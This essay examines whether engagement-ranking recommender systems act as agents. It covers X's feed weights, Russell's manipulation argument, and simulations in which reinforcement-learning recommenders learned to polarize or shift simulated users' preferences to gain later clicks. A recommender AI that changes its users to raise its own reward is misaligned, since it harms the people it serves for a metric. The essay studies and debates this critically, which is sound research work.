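# Are engagement-optimizing recommender systems tools or agents?

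## How feeds are ranked, and what "tool" and "agent" mean here

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a much larger stock, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop, or posts and videos on a social media platform. On many large platforms, the default feed is no longer chronological. Instead, a system called a feed ranker scores candidate posts or videos for a user and puts them in order, mostly by predicting engagement, meaning measured user behavior such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

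The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others argue that such a ranker acts on its users as an agent would, changing them so that they engage more. Skeptics answer that the model only predicts, and that if anything pursues engagement, it is the process that keeps retraining the model, or the company that runs it. The dispute is partly about what words mean and partly about how the systems work, which is easier to establish.

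### From request to feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. According to the documentation for its May release (X, 2026), when a user opens the app, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and a model called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix uses one network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second network to do the same for each post, then selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's, as measured by dot product. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

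What survives goes to the ranking model, a transformer, which is the neural-network design behind current chatbots. For each post the model outputs the probability that this user will like it, reply, repost, click, watch the video, follow the author and so on. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions, including four hostile ones: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A separate piece of code then computes

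score = w₁·P(action₁) + w₂·P(action₂) + … ,

where each w is a fixed weight, positive for welcome actions and negative for hostile ones. The software sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. The model scores each post against the user's history alone, with no access to the other candidates. So within a single request it has no means of choosing one post to prepare the user for the next.

On August 13 X added the weights themselves. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing the post by copied link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. X multiplies each weight by the probability that the particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. X's developers added a comment to the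 code the next day to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a post has a like probability of 0.10 and a report probability of 0.0001, the like term adds 0.05 to its score and the report term subtracts about 0.023, a little under half of what the like term adds.

After computing the sum, the system adjusts each post's score in several ways. The fullest account of these adjustments is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose writer used AI to help read the August code, so its details deserve some caution. The writer counts about sixty predictions where the May documentation had fifteen. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Antipov reports the same 75% and a matching decay for repeated authors. X's statement that it has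 eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" may well be true of the model's inputs, but somebody at X still set by hand the weights and multipliers that turn the model's predictions into a feed.

The platform then logs how the user responds, and engineers train the next version of the model on those logs. Engineers also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version or a changed one, compare the two on a measure such as time spent or return visits, and keep the version that does better. Antipov notes that some of X's published parameters depend on which experimental group a user is in.

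The training loop is this repeated cycle of showing items, logging responses, retraining and selecting models. The frozen model is the trained ranker as it runs between updates, with its parameters fixed. It uses the same rule to make predictions from a user's history, but the user's feed can still change every hour because each new like is added to that history.

### Two posts and a choice of weights

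A small example shows the separate roles of the model and the weights in ranking. Suppose the model predicts a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01 for Post 1, and a like probability of 0.05 and a reply probability of 0.02 for Post 2.

| Weight on like | Weight on reply | Score of post 1 | Score of post 2 | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Post 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | Post 1 |
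| 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.125 | Post 2 |

The order flips between the top two rows, although the predictions are the same. Post 2 ranks first whenever a reply weighs more than five times as much as a like. The last row uses the weights X published in August, in which a reply weighs ten times as much as a like.

That ratio has changed over the years. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, a like counted as much as half a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, so a reply outweighed a like 54 to 1. Such comparisons are rough, since the right weight for an action also depends on how rare it is, but people at the company clearly keep adjusting the weights. In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that X had changed its code to favor posts from people who follow each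 other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes what appears to be the same change, a bonus of 15 that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual follows. If post 1 comes from a mutual follow and post 2 does not, post 1 now scores 0.25 and beats post 2, which scores 0.125, even though the model's predictions are again unchanged.

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. He pointed out that Twitter stored the formula apart from the code because the company needed to change the formula so often. He advised readers who care about a ranker's effects to look at how the company has configured it, what the models have learned, and the feedback loop between users and the algorithm, though they can learn little about the last two from code alone.

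### How the models learn

Most of the prediction described above comes from supervised learning. The learner receives past cases with the right answers and adjusts its parameters to make its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Here a case is a post that some user saw, and the answer is whether the user liked it. The learner is scored on accuracy, so correctly predicting that a user will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting a like.

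A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trial and error. It repeatedly picks from several options with unknown rewards and sees the reward only for the one it picked, so it has to balance using options that have worked against testing those it has little data on. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. In the standard version, a choice doesn't affect later situations. X's code includes an optional bandit for picking which little-seen post to try out on users, which is off by default according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

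Reinforcement learning drops that last assumption. The learner acts, receives a reward, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. Such a policy can give up reward now if doing so leads to situations where it can earn more later.

How much later reward counts depends on the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. The learner maximizes

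r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ,

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step on. Suppose video A brings 1 unit of watch time now and nothing afterwards, while video B brings 0.8 now and, because it starts a habit, an extra 0.1 at every later step. With γ = 0 the learner prefers A. With γ = 0.5 B is worth 0.9 and A still wins. With γ = 0.9 B is worth 1.7 and wins easily. The switch comes at γ = 2/3.

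A myopic ranker learns only from the immediate response to each item it shows, so it would pick A. A long-horizon ranker learns, usually through reinforcement learning, to maximize total engagement over many future steps, which includes the engagement that the habit produces.

### What people do, believe and want

All of these methods learn from behavior, which is a poor guide to its own causes. Suppose a user starts watching far more cycling videos. She may have come to care about cycling, she may have cared all along and just learned that a race is on, or the ranker may have shown her more cycling videos. The log looks the same in all three cases, but only the first is a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants rather than in what she knows or is shown.

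Platforms tend to treat what people engage with as what they want. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes the company's ranking as inferring what people are "into" from what they like, comment on and watch. Meta now also lets Facebook users say in their own words what they want to see more or less of, which is at least a second kind of evidence.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports research on how far people's behavior can differ from their stated wishes. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values. They then compared each user's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from accounts the user had chosen to follow and the other the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with the user's values than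 if they matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what angers them, which the ranker treats as interest. The result shows a mismatch between two measures of the same people and is not evidence that anyone's values changed.

The gap probably widens as platforms rely on actions that users hardly choose. In 2023 Narayanan found that Twitter's formula apparently did not use how long someone pauses over a post. He was glad, because people cannot help staring at trash. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that by August 2026 X gave a small weight to each predicted second of viewing. In October Elon Musk, who owns X, said that the company was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) calls the effect on feeds uncertain.

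### The "tool AI" debate

The words "tool" and "agent" come from an older argument about much more powerful systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, which uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver takes it or asks for another. It has no quantity of its own to maximize, so tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

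*Tools versus agents*, another forum post, quotes two short programs Karnofsky used to express the distinction. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. The tool then summarizes the result for a human, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, and could therefore choose the tool version.

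Feed rankers fit this scheme badly. The software scores the action "put this post at the top", and displaying the result carries out that action. Nobody reviews a list of proposed feeds before one appears. P also differs in kind, because a driver wants a short trip, whereas the platform chose predicted engagement for its own reasons. A defender of the tool reading can reply that the action that counts is the click, which the user performs. I doubt Karnofsky's definitions can settle this, because he wrote them for software that advises a person about some further act, and showing a post in a feed is both the advice and the act.

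Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classed Karnofsky's tool as a kind of "oracle", a system that plans and answers questions without modifying itself. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave a later and broader reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern grants that tools can be built but argues that they will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons, because agents can replace both tools and the people who check their output. Gwern's example of an agent replacing a tool is YouTube's move from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Firms will also be tempted to remove human reviewers because they slow decisions down. If review takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed. Gwern also argues that a system that can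 choose its own data, experiments and computations will learn better than one that cannot.

This is a forecast about what competition will favor, and it does not settle whether any particular ranker is a tool or an agent today. Gwern also turns Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. When drivers follow the routes it displays, traffic shifts, and an area can end up with worse congestion than before. But changing traffic does not make the software an agent, since a printed bus timetable changes traffic too. The effects would matter if they helped determine which routes the software goes on to display. A stronger point for Gwern's side is that GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting text, turned out to imitate agents rather well, so training a system purely to predict does not guarantee that it will behave like a mere predictor.

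### Where to look for an agent

Karnofsky's distinction mixes together three kinds of criterion that can give different verdicts on the same system.

One way to classify a system is by what its builders intended. A tool by design is a system built to produce an output, such as a prediction, for someone else's purpose. By X's own description, its ranking model is a tool by design.

Another definition is based on what the system does. An agent by behavior is a system whose outputs are best explained as chosen for the results they bring about. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, "as to any set of actions", so such a fit alone doesn't show that a system is an agent. Explaining the outputs by their results also has to work better than a plainer explanation, such as "it sorts posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions".

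The remaining kind of criterion is whether the system has internal parts that represent the consequences of possible outputs and select among the outputs on that basis. Formal definitions of agency make one or another of these ideas precise. A system designed as a tool can easily also be an agent by its behavior.

It also matters which system one applies them to. In the two-post example, the training loop produced the model, the frozen model supplied the probabilities, and the company chose to count a reply as ten likes. Any of the three could be considered the thing that optimizes engagement, and people with different views about feeds differ largely in which one they pick.

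The case for calling a ranker an agent depends heavily on how far ahead companies train it to optimize. If deployed rankers are myopic, the frozen model has had no training signal that favors habits or changed tastes, and the case has to rest on something else. If long-horizon rankers are common, the case is much easier to make. Whether feeds change what users want at all is a separate question. A ranker could be trained in a way that favors changing preferences and still fail to change them, or feeds could shift preferences as a side effect that nothing selected for.

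These facts don't settle what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the frozen model, it is a function from histories to probabilities. If it includes the training loop, its outputs help create the data that shape its next version. If it includes the company, it contains people who want revenue, so it clearly contains agents.

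## The view that the ranker acts as an agent on its users

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for this view in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media companies, he wrote, typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximize clicks. The obvious way to get clicks is to show people things they like to click on. Russell argued that an algorithm can do better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. His argument has four premises:

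1. The algorithm learns to maximize clicks.
2. A more predictable user brings more clicks, because the algorithm can pick items that this user is likely to click.
3. What a user sees changes the user, and some of these changes make the user more predictable.
4. An algorithm that learns to maximize a quantity will find whatever actions raise it, including actions that work by changing its environment. Here the environment is the user's mind.

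The algorithm will therefore learn to make its users more predictable. Russell added that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm would tend to push people toward extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

A ranker can get more clicks from a user with a strong taste, provided it can identify that taste and has enough content to satisfy it. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. Suppose one user clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts, while another clicks on 90% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Given an even mix, both click half the time. But a ranker that chooses what to show can get a 90% click rate from the second user by showing only left-wing posts, while the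 first user's rate stays at 50% whatever the mix.

This view depends mostly on the premise that the ranker learns to change its users. An algorithm learns to change people if its training rewards it for the clicks that come after the change, and not otherwise.

### Two items

Suppose a ranker shows a user one item at each step and has two to choose from. She clicks on item A with probability 0.5, and seeing it changes nothing. She clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time, but seeing it once raises that probability to 0.7 from then on. The expected number of clicks is:

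| Steps | Always show A | Always show B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

A myopic ranker shows A because A's immediate value of 0.5 is higher than B's 0.4. A long-horizon ranker that counts all ten steps shows B. Over an unlimited horizon with discount factor γ, always showing A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and always showing B is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ), so B has the higher value whenever γ is above 1/3.

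Compared with A, B loses 0.1 clicks at the first step and gains 0.2 at every later step. For an initial loss c and a gain g at each later step, the threshold is γ = c/(c + g). If seeing B raised its click probability to only 0.51, the gain would shrink to 0.01 and the threshold would rise to about 0.91. A sufficiently patient learner would therefore benefit from even a slight effect on the user if it could detect the effect, but skeptics doubt that real effects are large enough to detect.

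A myopic ranker can also end up showing B. Engineers might mix random items into the feed to collect data, and if B is one of them, seeing it raises the user's probability of clicking B to 0.7. The myopic ranker predicts this correctly and keeps showing B. It benefits from the change, although nothing in its training favored causing that change.

As with the cycling videos, the numbers don't show whether B gave the user a new taste or showed her something she already liked. A long-horizon ranker would pick B either way, so it could select items for their effects on people without changing their preferences.

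### How Russell restated the argument

In his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, Russell repeated the argument in nearly the same words as in the book. The New Statesman (2021) quotes him as saying that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". Soon afterwards he made the argument again on a World Economic Forum podcast, with several changes.

He was more cautious about the evidence, which he called suggestive but "not conclusive". He still said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, but he now added "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". This claim is much weaker than the book's, because a model can show what an algorithm would learn under certain assumptions, but not what happened at Facebook.

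On the podcast, Russell was also more explicit about the objective, saying that the algorithm learns a policy that maximizes the long-term rate of clicking. The book described the objective as click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. A myopic ranker also maximizes that probability, and in the two-item example it picks A. The argument therefore depends on the long-term objective, but that is a factual claim about how companies train their rankers, and the model that X has published predicts reactions to single posts.

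Russell also said he thought the polarization was a by-product the companies had not intended. The algorithm has no explicit objective to radicalize anyone and does not know that human beings exist, because it represents each person only as a history of what it showed them and what they clicked. He partly blamed people in the clickbait and disinformation industries, who he said had hijacked the algorithms' power to change users. He expected future systems with some knowledge of human psychology to be much more effective at changing users.

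To explain what a long-term policy is, Russell compared the algorithm to himself planning a trip to San Francisco and getting out of his chair as the first step. He has San Francisco in mind when he stands up, but his argument doesn't require the ranker to represent the user's later state. In the two-item example, the rule "show B" is enough, and the ranker can learn it by trial and error. If being an agent requires such a representation, Russell's argument does not show that rankers are agents, so it fits the behavioral definition better.

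His own definition is far looser than either. On the podcast he defined an agent as anything that acts based on what it has perceived, and gave a thermostat as an example. By that standard every feed ranker is an agent, including one that just sorts posts by date, and everyone in this dispute can accept that.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans tried to state exactly what a recommender would have to learn for Russell's worry to come true. David Krueger and colleagues had already studied a related effect with a different kind of learner. Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to cover the reinforcement-learning designs in recent research on recommendation.

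They begin by writing recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of:

- states, which record what the system recently showed and how the user responded, for example the number of clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day;
- actions, each of which is an item or a batch of items to show next;
- a reward function, which might give 1 for a click and 0 otherwise;
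- a transition function, which gives the probability that showing a certain item in a certain state leads to a certain next state;
- a discount factor γ.

The user's opinions affect the transition probabilities but do not appear in this list. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests and opinions that the record leaves out.

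They then draw the problem as a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with squares for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, connected by arrows that show what affects what. Two kinds of path lead from a decision to a reward:

recommendation → click record → reward

recommendation → hidden opinions → later click record → later reward

Designers intend the short path, on which the system gets a click by showing something the user will click on. The long path runs through the user's opinions. In the terminology of these diagrams, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on any variable that lies on a path from its decision to its reward. If it can also raise its expected reward by moving that variable in some direction, it has an "instrumental goal" to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when a recommender has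 an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions.

This is a weak condition. The authors drew the diagram's arrow from recommendations to opinions because they wanted to acknowledge that such an effect is possible. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so telling a cycling fan about a race would count as tampering if it raised her later clicks. As they point out, a recommender may also fail to learn something learnable.

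So they add a stricter definition. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The long-horizon ranker in the two-item example meets this definition. It shows B to a new user, but the same training would have taught it to show A if B's click probability always stayed at 0.4, so its choice depends on B's effect on the user.

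Taken literally, though, the definition also covers the myopic ranker. Once a user has seen B by accident, the myopic ranker shows her B again, which it would not have learned to do in a world where B had no effect. Its choice differs between the two worlds only for users who have already changed. To distinguish changing a user from serving a changed user, one has to compare the rankers' choices for someone who has not yet seen B. For that user, the myopic ranker picks A in both worlds, and only the long-horizon ranker's choice differs.

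Other researchers had proposed fixes for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own reward is computed. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of them would not help here. A recommender that changes a user does not change how its reward is computed from her clicks. Most of the fixes also require that hidden quantities not affect what the system observes next, but a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on the user's hidden opinions. One fix that might carry over is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original interests instead of her actual clicks. But if she became interested in politics on her own, her feed would still be based on her old interests.

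### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The five simulated users start with different probabilities of clicking on posts from each source. For left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts respectively, these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the "strong left" user, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1 for the "moderate left" user, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for the centrist. The two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones.

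Kasirzadeh and Evans then made it possible for the recommender to change its users. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the probability cannot exceed 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist does not change. They based this loosely on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

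Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the ranker showed her four right-wing posts first, those would get only 0.4 clicks on average but would raise her click probability for left-wing posts to the ceiling. The remaining 26 posts, all left-wing, would then get 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9. The ranker would therefore get more clicks by starting with posts that annoy her.

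The recommender had no access to these probabilities. Its only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, for each state and action, of the total reward to come. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. They used the simple version of Q-learning rather than the neural-network version common in recent research because only the simple one provably converges to the best policy.

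After training, the researchers ran the learned policy 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. It showed mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, which these users rarely click, and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user posts they already liked. The same pattern appeared with new users who were not part of the training, including some with more extreme starting views.

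This is strong evidence that the recommender chose posts for their effect on users, since nothing else explains a long run of posts that hardly anyone clicks on. The paper's stricter definition requires a comparison with a second recommender trained with the polarizing effect switched off, but the paper doesn't report one. The closest thing to a control is the centrist, where the odd middle phase doesn't appear.

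They also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline, which shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The baseline got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner kept settling on the tampering policy although a harmless one would have done about as well. But the baseline is not entirely harmless, and it may do well partly because it polarizes people by accident. Its ten random posts include, on average, three or four from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.2 those would take the strong-left user most of the way to the ceiling.

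### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

The researchers wrote the polarizing effect into this simulation as a rule. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for companies to learn such effects from their own logs and check a new ranker before releasing it.

The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. At each step the network estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula converts the estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training rewards accurate predictions. The records don't contain preferences, so the network has to infer them and how they change. To forecast the effect of a new ranker, the researchers have the ranker choose a feed, use the network to predict the user's choice, add the feed and the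 predicted choice to the history, and repeat.

One then has to decide which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues instead name two outcomes they consider fairly safe: the user's preferences stay the same, or they undergo a "natural" shift, defined as the change that a feed of randomly chosen items would produce. They then ask how much the items a user picked under the new ranker would be worth to her if she had her initial preferences, or the ones a random feed would have given her. A ranker scores badly if its users enjoy what they watch only because it changed their preferences.

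They tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and she values an item more the closer its direction is to hers. Users expect future feeds to look like the current one and gradually adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy. The researchers adapted this idea from an economic theory of chosen preferences. They also made users with tastes near either of two points on the circle choose less randomly, to build in Russell's premise that some tastes make people more predictable and therefore more profitable.

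The researchers compared a myopic ranker, a ranker trained with reinforcement learning (RL) for long-term engagement, and another RL ranker whose training also rewarded it for staying close to the safe shifts. With full access to the users' true preferences, they measured:

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | RL | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user's current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
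| the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The RL ranker got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. On the sum of the three measures, the RL ranker scored 35% worse than the myopic ranker, which scored 40% worse than the penalized one. The myopic ranker was not harmless despite its short horizon, since it also pushed users toward a single spot on the circle, though less strongly.

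The 40% gap is weak evidence by itself, because the penalized ranker was trained to maximize the same sum on which it then scored best. The engagement row matters more to a company, and few companies would voluntarily accept the loss it shows. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the myopic ranker's score.

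The researchers then repeated the test using only the learned network, as a company would have to. The network put the rankers in the right order, and its estimate for the penalized ranker was nearly right, but it gave the unpenalized RL ranker a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A safety check with this error could still be useful for comparing systems, but using it with a fixed passing score would be risky because it makes the manipulative system look twice as good as it is.

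The random feed is also a debatable standard. In the simulation it moved users' tastes too, in the opposite direction from the other rankers, and it is hard to see why that movement should count as natural. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some people welcome changes in their tastes. Their example is a man who dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushroom dishes would benefit him, but the random-feed standard could flag the change as a problem. They conclude that a solution requires knowing people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their preferences. They admit that this would not fully solve the problem, since a recommender could then try to change the meta-preferences.

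Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalize some harmless rankers. The choice of standard matters less to whether a ranker is an agent, because a ranker can select items for their effect on a person whether or not she would approve of it.

### Built-in levers

Both simulations gave the learner a way to change users that led to more clicks later. Both learners used it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had to learn which users it could polarize and in which direction. This supports Russell's premise about learning, at least for small problems where the learner can try everything many times. But neither simulation is evidence that real people can be changed in this way, because the researchers built that possibility into the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on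 its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like that. They also write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

The publicity omitted that caution. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". The systems were three or four small programs interacting with simulated users.

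Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on the user-tampering paper but is more careful in its claims. Sparr rewarded recommenders directly for shifting simulated users' political beliefs, to explore how someone could manipulate users on purpose. He wrote that the thesis was not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

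Some later simulations change the assumptions about users. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their preferences won't drift. If the user in the two-item example kept her preference for B from growing, B's click probability would stay at 0.4, and the ranker would get the most clicks by showing her A, however far ahead it optimized.

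*SimUSER* (2025) replaces hand-written simulated users with language models. In one test, 50 of these simulated users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. They rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of browsing. Ratings for action and horror tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages, and ratings for very different genres tended to be lower. Nobody wrote this effect in as a rule, which is an improvement on the earlier simulations. But a language model might rate horror films higher because it has just processed a long list of them, or because it learned from human writing that people come to like what they see often. The test also covers only how users respond, because the recommender followed a fixed rule and did not learn to exploit the effect.

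*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out in a review of the field that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them, while experiments on real platforms are limited by company policies and short observation periods. Russell made a related complaint on the podcast, saying that social media companies record trillions of interactions a week but even Facebook's own oversight board cannot see that data.

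## The view that the ranker only predicts

In an April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff, 2021) asked for evidence that Russell's account was true of existing systems. He granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but he doubted that current ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing it would be small compared with the noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also set aside cases where the ranker only informs people. For example, introducing someone to a YouTube channel may lead to many later clicks without changing what she wants.

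The noise problem depends on how much data the learner has. In the weak version of the two-item example, seeing item B raises its click probability to 0.51, while item A stays at 0.50. A learner would need about 20,000 showings of each item before the gap between them was twice its standard error. No single user supplies that many, but a large platform can pool them across users. It is harder to work out which of the hundreds of items a person saw last month made her click today. Present tastes are an obstacle even with perfect data, because showing B loses 0.1 clicks at once and gains 0.01 at each later step, so it takes ten later steps to make up the loss.

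A commenter, Ozzie Gooen, answered that people do seem to change after long exposure to partisan news, and that preferences are hard to separate from information, as with views about abortion. Freitas-Groff replied that long exposure takes many recommendations, and that the clicks on those recommendations should influence the algorithm far more than any effect on later behavior. He wrote that he would find it "quite scary" to be wrong about that, since people would be much easier to influence than he had thought. Another commenter, nora, defended Russell on the condition that people are malleable in this way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it. Nora thought both were probably true.

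Even if both hold, a myopic ranker has no training signal for later clicks. Showing B to a new user to gain those clicks would require the model to predict a higher click probability for B than for A, and at least one of the two predictions would be wrong. Training on immediate responses corrects such errors. Some will survive where data are scarce, but the training doesn't favor errors that steer users over errors that don't.

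### What "intentionally" could mean

The commenter reallyeli thought Russell had overlooked a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result and click on more of it, but the algorithm need not have radicalized them "intentionally". Freitas-Groff said he also favored this explanation.

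SamClarke, another commenter, asked what it would mean for a current model to do anything intentionally. The company deploys the model that did best on the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. If changing users is a good way to reduce the loss, SamClarke argued, it doesn't matter whether the model intends to change them. This is a good reply when the loss covers what users do after they have changed. But if engineers score all candidate models on the same logged responses, no candidate can improve its score by changing users.

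reallyeli then proposed to drop the word and ask for the best explanation of why training selected this model. Does that explanation mention changes in users? Suppose that extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable. Would training still select a model that showed them as much of it? reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks right away.

More generally, the question is whether a system would have come to act differently if its actions had had different effects. This is the counterfactual adaptation test, and it suits the behavioral definition of an agent because it requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the model.

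Freitas-Groff had suggested a different experiment, which would compare how predictable a group that uses a recommender and a group that doesn't are in the same environment. As reallyeli pointed out, this could show that recommenders change people, but not why recommenders choose the items they do. reallyeli suggested instead giving the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that they are less likely to click on but that polarizes those who do.

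### The test on two items

That choice is nearly the same as the one in the two-item example. The table gives each ranker's choice for a user who has not yet seen B. A's click probability is fixed at 0.5, and the long-horizon ranker has a horizon of ten steps.

| B's first click probability | Later click probability of B | Myopic ranker shows | Long-horizon ranker shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | A | B |
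| 0.4 | 0.4 | A | A |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | B | B |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | B | B |

With B at 0.4, as before, only the long-horizon ranker's choice depends on the later rise. With B at 0.6, both rankers show B whether or not the rise exists. The rise increases the long-horizon ranker's estimate for ten steps of B from 6.0 clicks to 6.9, but both figures are higher than the 5.0 clicks it estimates for A.

If extreme political content is like the 0.6 version of B, as reallyeli guessed, then finding a lot of it in people's feeds doesn't favor either Russell's explanation or the simpler one. In that case, the item that changes users is also the most popular, so even a ranker that would give up clicks to change its users doesn't have to.

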